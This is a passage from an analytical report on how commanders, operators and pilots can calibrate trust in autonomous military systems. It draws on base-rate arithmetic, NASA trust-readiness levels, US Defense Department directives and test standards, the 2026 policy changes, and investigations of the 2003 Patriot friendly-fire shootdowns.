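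The four-to-one ratio is a judgment about what matters in the mission, which a developer has no special authority to make. Developers make a similar judgment, perhaps without noticing, when they decide how strong the evidence must be before the software raises an alarm. *Performance metrics in machine learning* describes a simulated comparison in which a miss counted 20 times as much as a false alarm. The alarm setting that scored best on F1, a standard performance measure, led to losses about 70% higher than one chosen to keep misses low. The paper recommends reporting any such setting with the rule used to choose it and the relative weights given to misses and false alarms.

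A friendly pilot cares about the risk to their own aircraft over many passes. If each pass over the battery carries an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one in 20 passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. But the passes may not be independent. If a faulty transponder causes the error, the battery might flag one aircraft every time and never flag another. The developer's 1% would still be correct on average, but far too low for the pilot with the faulty transponder.

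#### Correcting for a new base rate

People who know the new base rate can correct for it without running another test. Flores and colleagues note that developers often train diagnostic software on samples that are more evenly split between sick and healthy people than clinic patients are. Their correction rescales the odds. In the identifier's test, the odds that an alarm is right are 95 to 1. Multiplying these by the field's starting odds of 1 to 999 gives 95 to 999, or the 8.7% probability shown in the table.

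Deciding whether to act on an alarm is harder when the hostile share is uncertain or changing, as it would be at the start of an attack. If the share rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, an alarm would be right 83% of the time, and the operator's best decision would switch from holding fire to firing, even though the software hadn't changed. The developer couldn't have known the share that day, and the operator might not know it either.

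The correction also assumes that hostile and friendly tracks look the same in the field as they did in the test. New tactics, bad weather or jamming could change the 95% and the 1% as well.

### Nine levels of trust readiness

This problem is especially hard for space agencies because they can't fully reproduce space on the ground, and a collision in orbit could create debris that causes more collisions. NASA has long rated the maturity of technology on a scale from 1 to 9. Hobbs and colleagues' 2022 paper, from a partnership between NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, adds a separate scale for trust. The table applies it to a hypothetical spacecraft that learns to dock with a satellite.

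| Level | Who judges | Evidence added | Docking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | The concept promises acceptable performance | The control method seems reasonable |
| 2 | Designer | The system's behavior makes sense | Simulated docking goes as expected |
| 3 | Tester | Someone other than the designer accepts and understands it | It performs acceptably in simulated tests |
| 4 | Tester | It holds up in varied conditions, including ones likely to cause errors | The tester varies the docking task |
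| 5 | Operator | An operator accepts and understands it in simulation | An operator watches a stand-in vehicle on Earth |
| 6 | Operator | The setting resembles the real one | It runs on the flight hardware |
| 7 | Operator | The setting is the real one | It carries out preplanned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | Operator | It holds up in varied conditions, including known causes of error | It docks from many starting points, inspects and flies in formation |
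| 9 | All operators | The whole community accepts and understands it across conditions | Operators ask to use it |

Hobbs and colleagues want operators to contribute from the beginning, but the first four levels don't depend on the operators' judgment. Software could therefore reach level 4 with excellent test results but no direct evidence that an operator understands it.

For the imaginary identifier, level 7 might be the first level at which anyone sees the real mix of traffic. Trainers have good reason to fill a simulator with attacks, since an operator who saw one hostile track in 1,000 would get little practice. But operators trained this way might learn that alarms are nearly always right. They could pass level 5 with trust that was well calibrated for the simulator but dangerously high for the field.

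The higher levels also include ways to gather evidence without taking the full risk at once. A satellite in orbit can practice docking with a partner simulated by a computer on the ground. Two real satellites can then rehearse an approach to within 1 km while staying 50 km apart. Another method is to let the software choose actions but not carry them out. NASA did this with a program that chose scientific targets for a Mars rover, and let it carry out more of the steps as confidence grew. An air-defense crew could likewise run new identification software alongside the old version, without acting on its output, and count its false alarms in real traffic.

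The scale measures acceptance, and a community of operators can accept a system that it shouldn't. Hobbs and colleagues therefore plot trust against a second scale for the readiness of the autonomy, so that high trust with low readiness shows up as overconfidence. Neither scale has a level for the commander, who might want to use an accepted system on an unfamiliar mission, or for users such as the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues present the levels as a starting point and ask for reports from anyone who tries them.

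Two later proposals give more weight to the people who will use a system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes making human readiness a formal checkpoint alongside technical readiness, much as aviation authorities certify pilots on new aircraft. Operators would have to know the system's limits, how it fails and what to do when it raises an alert. The paper acknowledges that judging operators' readiness can be subjective. In *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which covers AI agents that map disasters from satellite images, the organization that will use the maps sets the passing scores. An agent must first take a test that includes unanswerable questions, then work through past emergencies so that evaluators can compare its maps with those people delivered at the time.

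### Updates, adversaries and learning

A system can also lose a level. Patriot's software has gone through many versions, and evidence about one version may not hold for the next. Hobbs and colleagues summarize a readiness scale for machine learning in which any change made in response to monitoring or feedback sends a fielded system from level 9 back to level 7. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) would also allow a downgrade even if the software hasn't changed, for example because the evidence has expired or the operating conditions are different. Under such a rule, a Patriot battery that moved from an empty border to the edge of a busy airport could lose its rating until someone tested it there.

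People can't be relied on to notice that an update has made an agent worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports an experiment in which 280 people corrected an agent's moves in a simple computer game, and the agent then received an update. Participants were warned that updates could do harm. One group compared the old and new versions on the board where they had made their corrections. When the update had made the agent worse across many boards, this group picked the better version only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for a group that saw a board chosen to show the difference between the versions. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had been shown.

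The players weren't experts, and a game is very different from a weapon. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of demonstrating an update in the natural way, by replaying the fault that prompted it. Operators would learn more from the cases where the old and new versions differ most, but someone has to find those cases first. The Defense Science Board describes one way to look for them. Engineers added a second processor to some systems, including Aegis, so that operators could see the effect of a new function before it became part of the live system.

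Adversaries create a different difficulty because they choose which cases the system will face. Suppose the identifier misses 5% of hostile tracks, all of them aircraft flying one unusual approach. In a random test, it catches 95% of attackers. An enemy who discovers the weakness will send every aircraft that way, and the identifier will catch none of them. The developer's figure was a correct average over the test cases, but the enemy had no reason to reproduce those cases.

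The board compared this with commercial autonomy, where a company can often arrange the surroundings to suit the machine and leave the difficult tasks to people. A warehouse owner can put markers on the floor, and no one is trying to make the robots fail. Attackers can also compromise military systems in several ways, such as through sensors, communication links, suppliers and remote updates. The board recommended using "red teams," independent groups that look for weaknesses as an enemy would, at every stage from early design to training. It still expected some weaknesses to remain undiscovered at deployment.

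If the system learns in the field, an enemy may be able to corrupt what it learns. The board warned that staged events could "mis-train" software by giving it a false picture of what is normal. For example, harmless flights repeated along one route for weeks might lead an identifier to classify anything on that route as friendly.

Learning weakens the developer's evidence even when nobody interferes with the system. Two identical batteries that learn from different traffic will gradually diverge, so test results from one will apply less and less to the other. The board concluded that testers can't exhaustively test software that learns, partly because the right answer may change as the software gains experience. It proposed repeated testing throughout the system's life and suggested giving human teammates a training history for each machine, similar to a soldier's service record. It also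 suggested trying new test methods on logistics software, where experts can readily judge a plan and operators can return to an earlier version if the new one behaves badly.

### How far better testing can go

One reply is that developers simply haven't tested well enough. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe a "trust gap" in which people don't trust a system enough to test it further because it has had too little testing. They try to break this cycle by making the tests more realistic in stages, and they report results from orbit.

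The test case was a neural network that steered a small satellite. It had to keep a sensor pointed at a target but at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simulations, then ten tests with the flight processor and eight that added other satellite hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated and showed that the commands came too fast for the satellite to settle between them. In orbit, the network behaved much as it had on the ground, and the satellite's orientation was usually within 5 degrees of what the tests indicated.

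This is good evidence that careful testing can narrow the gap, at least for a task with well-understood physics and no opponent. It is weaker evidence that testing can predict performance, because the team made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position and motion, which nobody could have known precisely in advance. Hobbs and colleagues say that tests before a flight are mainly useful for showing trends and the range of performance to expect.

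The developer of the imaginary identifier could also test it on a realistic mix of traffic, or at least report how reliable its alarms would be at several base rates. Making the alarms reliable enough would take more work. For an alarm to be right 80% of the time when 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,200. To be 95% confident of having reached that rate, testers would need roughly 12,600 independent friendly tracks in a row without a single false flag. Simulation can supply that many tracks, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that they resemble real traffic. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended running thousands of simulated cases and then checking the most extreme ones in the real world.

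Tests before deployment can't cover what changes afterward, so Hobbs and colleagues' 2026 framework adds protection at run time. A "watchdog" program predicts when the main software is about to perform badly. On the satellite, its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the network stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, as the satellite turned away from the Sun. Nearly six minutes' warning would be valuable to an operator. But the watchdog was trained on simulations, and it rated this situation as similar to those in its training, so the flight didn't show whether it would recognize a truly new one.

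The framework also includes "guardrails," which block or modify commands that would break a safety rule. They work best for rules a computer can check directly, such as a minimum angle from the Sun. A guardrail could stop a battery from firing into a protected air corridor. To enforce a rule against firing on friendly aircraft, it would first have to identify them, and it might make the same mistakes as the identifier.

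Hobbs and colleagues expect the need for run-time protection to grow. For now, engineers train spacecraft software on the ground and leave it unchanged in flight, which gives them plenty of time to test it. Later they may send up regular updates, and eventually the software may train itself in orbit. Engineers would then have less opportunity to test each version before use, and safety would depend heavily on the watchdogs and guardrails.

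*Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), concluded that assurance depends on context and is never "once and for all." It called on developers to state what their evidence does and doesn't guarantee, and how sensitive it is to a change in conditions. For the identifier, developers would hand over the 95% and the 1% together with the mix of tracks in the test, the kinds of aircraft and jamming it included, the software version and the cost ratio behind the alarm setting. A commander's staff could then calculate the 8.7% before the battery deployed, and would know which changes in the field should lead them to recalculate it.

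## What official rules and test standards demand

In the United States, the main rule for deciding whether a developer's evidence is good enough to put a weapon into service is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Kathleen Hicks, who had said in 2021 that bringing AI into the armed forces was "about trust," approved it in January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected and makes particular officials responsible for getting the evidence, but it doesn't set a level of trust that anyone must reach.

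The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban any type of weapon. As Lawfare explains, it determines which ones need an extra review before development. People have misread it in opposite ways. According to a War on the Rocks article by someone whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the department believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited.

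### Human judgment

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Its glossary defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. For some weapons, the commander's decision to send them may be the only human judgment involved.

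A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, identify and rank them first. An air-defense battery is therefore autonomous in automatic mode and semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode. The classification depends on what the operator is supposed to do. If automation bias leads a tired operator to accept every label, the software is choosing the targets in practice, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the extra review.

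The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. It might not cover a program that recommends targets to a headquarters, unless the program is part of a weapon system. Yet a commander may depend on that program's output just as an operator depends on a label.

### Tests, displays and training

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give confidence that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. This requirement is close to what the commander needs to know about the operating envelope.

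The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests, since such changes can leave the developer's results out of date. Retesting still depends on someone noticing the change.

An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures for them. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The definition is sensible, but it leaves open how many unintended engagements are acceptable and who should tell the commander the number.

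Operators get the most detailed provisions. Their displays must be easy for a trained person to understand, distinguish the operator's tasks from the system's, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements address several barriers to trust that the Defense Science Board identified. But status feedback isn't necessarily a run-time indicator of trustworthiness. A display could correctly show that the radar and software are working on a day when most of the alarms are false.

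The services must certify that operators have had suitable training. They must also set up training that helps operators and commanders understand the system's abilities, its limits and how an enemy might interfere with it. The directive does not require the services to certify commanders' training, although a commander who misunderstands those limits can expose many crews to the same error.

It does restrict how the heads of the combatant commands, which direct US forces by region or function, may use a weapon. Their use must fit the weapon's design, testing, approval and operator training. A commander who wanted to use a defensive system for a new kind of attack might need fresh approval from Washington, however much the local crews trusted the system.

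### The senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons that need the extra review go through it twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

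At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans for testing. At the second, they check that crews have demonstrated the displays and training, that a system is in place to monitor changes in use, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Lawyers review the weapon both times. An approved weapon must go through review again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

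The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this requirement. It also exempts systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select equipment rather than people as targets. A battery that shoots down missiles over a base would probably be exempt.

Exempting such defenses from review makes practical sense, since the crew may have only seconds to respond. But they are also the weapons most likely to endanger a friendly pilot overhead. Before development, reviewers check whether the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets," a term that includes that pilot. This check isn't on the list for the review before fielding, and an exempt battery goes through neither review. The battery must still meet the general rules on testing, displays and training.

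### Does the 2023 directive still stand?

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense ("secretary of war" in the memorandum) 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and required annual reviews after that.

Whether the department met it is uncertain. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued that the definitions needed an update. On December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's latest plans for autonomy without mentioning a new directive, but that article was about a different subject. The 2023 text was in force when Trump ordered the update but may not be now, so anyone who relies on the exemptions or approvals described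 above should check for a later version.

### Testing whether operators can trust the system

A separate Department of Defense manual, 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers the tests themselves. It took effect in December 2024 and applies to both AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It addresses several of the problems that make a developer's results misleading.

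Testers must keep a dataset that the developer never sees. It must represent real operating conditions and include examples unlike those used in training. Test plans must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the software catches. The imaginary aircraft identifier had high accuracy and recall in the field, but a precision of only 8.7%. Reporting all three measures would expose the low precision, provided the test data contained a realistic mix of friendly and hostile aircraft.

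CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations. It recommends that the offices running weapons programs work early with testers and operators to choose better measures.

The manual goes further than the directive on trust. Testers must evaluate how well the "user," who is the operator in most of these tests, can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected operating conditions. They must also assess whether the operator can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm, and evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system."

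That last phrase poorly describes what operators need. A crew that trained on a simulator full of attacks could be very confident in the software, and a tester could record that confidence, even though it would be badly misplaced in the field. A warier crew might look worse in the test but make better decisions in service.

The requirements on prediction and reaction are more useful because they can show whether an operator knows when to doubt the system. Testers could ask a crew which labels it expects to be wrong, or introduce a fault and see whether anyone stops the engagement. The manual leaves the choice of method to testers. It calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, but gives no trust scale, target score or rule for comparing an operator's confidence with the system's performance.

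The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labeled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. But the White House memorandum orders agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to national security staff "without delay." The manual therefore doesn't cover the systems the government most wants to adopt quickly. The memorandum also orders officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, which could help fill this gap.

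### Which role the rules neglect

The table compares what these documents require. The memorandum sets policy for all national security AI, so it is much less specific than the weapons directive.

| | Who must be satisfied | Evidence | When | Who must act if trust proves misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, general rules | The service that owns the weapon, and Pentagon test officials | Realistic tests, legal review, operator training | Before fielding, with monitoring afterward | The operator stops the weapon where possible; the service monitors and retests it |
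| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Three senior officials at each stage | Design and test plans, then demonstrated controls and results | Before development and before fielding; again after a substantial change | The service resubmits a substantially changed weapon |
| Manual 5000.101 | Operational testers | Data withheld from developers, tests with operators | Before fielding and during service | The operator reacts to odd behavior; the program manager sets triggers for new tests |
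| NSPM-11 | Agency heads, including the secretary of defense | Testing for reliability, robustness and control | Before and during use | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |

All of these rules and standards do the least for the user, in this case the pilot, because they don't require anyone to give pilots evidence that would justify their trust. Nobody has to check whether pilots understand when an air-defense battery is active, tell them how often it mistakes friendly aircraft for threats, or give them a way to report a near miss. The directive protects pilots mainly by requiring others to prevent unintended engagements, and separate military procedures for managing airspace may add to that protection.

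The rules cover the commander better, though less well than the operator. The directive requires training for commanders and limits how they can use a weapon. The manual's requirements on prediction, confidence and reaction apply to whoever works with the system. None of them specifically tests whether a commander can judge if a mission is suitable, so a battery with an excellent crew could pass and still be sent to the wrong place.

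### From duties to practice

A directive assigns duties but doesn't show whether anyone carried them out. For example, Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, seven years after the first directive created it. When asked about this in January 2023, a defense official declined to comment on individual weapons.

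There may be an innocent explanation, since a weapon that fits an exemption doesn't need the review. The department could also have conducted reviews later, or in secret. Neither outsiders nor most of the people who will have to work near the weapons can tell which explanation is right. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive.

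More recently, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that the department's AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons that recognize targets or see through camouflage. This doesn't prove that any of those weapons is unsafe, but it gives commanders a reason to ask for test results instead of assuming that a fielded system met every standard.

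### The case for speed and the case for caution

The White House blames slow adoption on "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and says competitors have kept deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Its memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The Department of War had already issued three memoranda in January 2026 that, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed.

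The most concrete argument for haste involves drones. According to the War on the Rocks article, electronic warfare in Ukraine can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a more autonomous drone may be able to continue when a remotely controlled one can't. Soldiers also need defenses against enemy drones. In Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat." Waiting for a better-tested defense is also risky for soldiers under attack.

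In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new directive compressed testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by closing their bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy might also manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. One of the letter's questions, as listed by the Office of Senator Gallego, is how the update will prevent friendly fire against US servicemembers. This is one of the few points in the policy debate where the user's needs are central.

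Neither side estimates how many lives would be saved or lost through faster fielding. If no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review by 2019, the review itself can't have delayed many weapons before then. It may still have discouraged people from proposing them, especially if they thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. Clearer rules would fix that without reducing testing. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision was meant to make the process clearer, with a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, and that it set no major new limits on development. Officials could also move quickly by using the waiver for urgent needs.

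Ordinary purchasing rules may be a bigger obstacle. Hegseth's recent counter-drone guidance aims to reform lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Buying equipment faster needn't weaken anyone's reasons to trust it, as long as the tests stay the same.

The 2026 policies also change what developers can do. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered in January that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. The June memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially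 change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Operators benefit from that last rule, because a supplier could otherwise switch off their software during a mission. But a developer is often the first to learn of a serious fault, so the rule makes it important that the developer's warning reaches someone in government who can act on it quickly. A ban on unsuitable uses would also have to come from the government, since a vendor that accepts "any lawful use" can no longer impose one by contract.

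### The Autonomous Warfare Command

*Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command. It would bring scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent obtained a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the target for an initial capability and January 7 as the deadline for choosing a commander to propose to the president. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress doesn't act.

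The command's approved mission is to work with industry to rapidly build and sustain affordable unmanned systems, and to win "the cost exchange," which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does. A cheap drone can be worth buying even if it often fails to reach its target. Commanders could accept many failures of that kind but very few in which the drone attacks friendly troops, so a single reliability figure that combines the two would be of little use to them.

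The memo set a December 4 deadline for directing the services on career fields for robotics, and those career fields could improve trust. Specialists who spent years with these machines could become something like the handlers that Roff and Danks proposed, with direct knowledge of how each system fails. The milestones that Vincent reports include none for testing standards or for training the commanders who will send the drones.

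## Accident investigations: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and related cases

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet on March 23, 2003 had completed its training and followed its rules of engagement. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine hit ballistic missiles, and the other two killed three friendly aircrew. In another incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

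### The Tornado

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) held a board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder, and British and American witness statements. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the board's findings.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's software identifies missiles partly by their flight path, and the descending jet fit the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, so the crew fired in self-defense.

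The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which answers identification queries, had passed a check before the engines started. It probably lost power later, and the cockpit instruments might not have shown the failure. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The Patriot battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used.

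The crew couldn't easily get a second opinion. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was working apart from its headquarters. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

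According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the software would probably have changed the aircraft's label if they had waited. Hawley puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because a minute might be long enough to contact another unit, while 10 seconds leaves a crew little choice but to follow its training. Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It concentrated on generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and gave little attention to false alarms.

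### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that batteries therefore stayed in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. The software could select a target but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error that investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed target, it began searching with its own seeker and found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty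 Hawk*.

The commanders had added a human decision, but someone could make it without realizing it, because an order that was harmless in one mode caused a missile to launch in the other.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command's inquiry found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The public summary didn't explain why. Better identification equipment might have saved White if the software mislabeled the jet itself, but a working transponder might have made no difference if the software was following a track that didn't correspond to any aircraft.

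Patriot may have been in different modes for the two shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents it was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This fits the British account of the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew decided to launch. If the modes did differ, Patriot shot down the Tornado with a human in the loop and the other friendly aircraft with a human on the loop.

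The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively removed the batteries from combat. The caution was understandable after two shootdowns in ten days, and luckily no more missiles came, but the rule left the system unable to do its main job reliably.

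### The F-16 and the view from the cockpit

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. No one was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, says the target was believed to be an enemy air-defense system.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, quotes a pilot who said afterward that aircrews "had no idea where the Patriots were" and that the radars regularly locked on to them. The pilot was glad that the Patriots now had one fewer radar to target aircraft with. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

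White's distrust was justified, but it gave him little protection because he still had to fly through the defended area to carry out his missions. The Tornado's crew followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base, but the board found that these procedures didn't account for the Patriot batteries' positions and likely lines of fire. Another procedure covered aircraft with a failed transponder, but the crew could follow it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

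The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's transponder with a query after takeoff, and modifying the Tornado to show a cockpit warning whenever the transponder failed. Both measures would give pilots evidence during the flight of whether their transponder was working.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol said that, with Iraq's air force grounded, there was no reason to fire at any airplane. A coalition pilot might have felt safe for the same reason. But a rule against firing at airplanes would not have stopped either launch, because the system had classified both targets as missiles.

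### What developers knew and commanders assumed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The resulting study drew on Hawley's long experience as a psychologist working on Patriot.

Its two main findings were "undisciplined automation," which Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, and misuse (overreliance) by crews. Hawley traces the misuse largely to earlier decisions by designers and the Army. Operators were left with the tasks the computer couldn't handle, but designers and testers paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

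Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in much more crowded skies, where it was easier to mistake one object for another, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed its speed against Iraqi Scud missiles. The mode's apparent success encouraged the Army to rely on it.

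Developers had good reason to be more cautious, because a series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The Army and its contractors assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. Operator training did not cover the problem either.

In a similar case in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding explains that the software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew this and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. The battery's crew trusted a system that its developers had trusted because they expected shorter runs.

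Before the 2003 war, commanders and crews generally believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army had also reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991. According to a July 2003 Army briefing (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had "atrophied." The Army's board of inquiry criticized training based on "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

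Commanders also underestimated how many chances the system would have to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board calculated that, with about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The board also found that the encrypted "friend or foe" system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

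### What operators could see

Patriot's screen displayed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. For the Tornado's track, the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile and then learned that the target hadn't answered the identification query. The software used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a missile, so the crew may have taken the symbol and the missing reply as two separate warnings when they rested partly on the same evidence.

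Sometimes the display gave no warning and a person had to give one. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, run in shouting "Don't shoot!" A crew can't depend on having someone from the manufacturer nearby, but the story shows that a developer may know much that the display doesn't convey.

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Tornado case supports this. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but it had learned to trust the system's label for the target and had few means of challenging it.

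Hawley also doubts that training can solve the whole problem. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for that job. This makes the Defense Science Board's main remedy, more operator involvement and control, harder to achieve. He doesn't oppose automation, and he thinks people would be overwhelmed if they tried to control each shot against a large missile attack.

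In response, the Army added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's labels. It also developed new software and tested it in 2006 with a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage an engagement alone. Crews in the test still made simulated friendly-fire errors too often. Their training for the test had gone badly, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the training. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

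### Patriot and Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system has much the same capabilities as Patriot, but the Navy gave people a larger role. Kahn and colleagues found that several qualified sailors took part in identifying a target on Aegis, and could identify it manually even when the system was in an autonomous mode. By contrast, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default.

The Navy also taught its crews that the equipment could fail. A 1991 training manual warned that the "friend or foe" system might be malfunctioning and advised getting as many air units as possible to investigate a contact that hadn't replied. That prepares crews for a broken transponder better than telling them to trust the system. But the manual also said that crews must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, so an Aegis ship might also have shot down a Tornado with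 a dead transponder.

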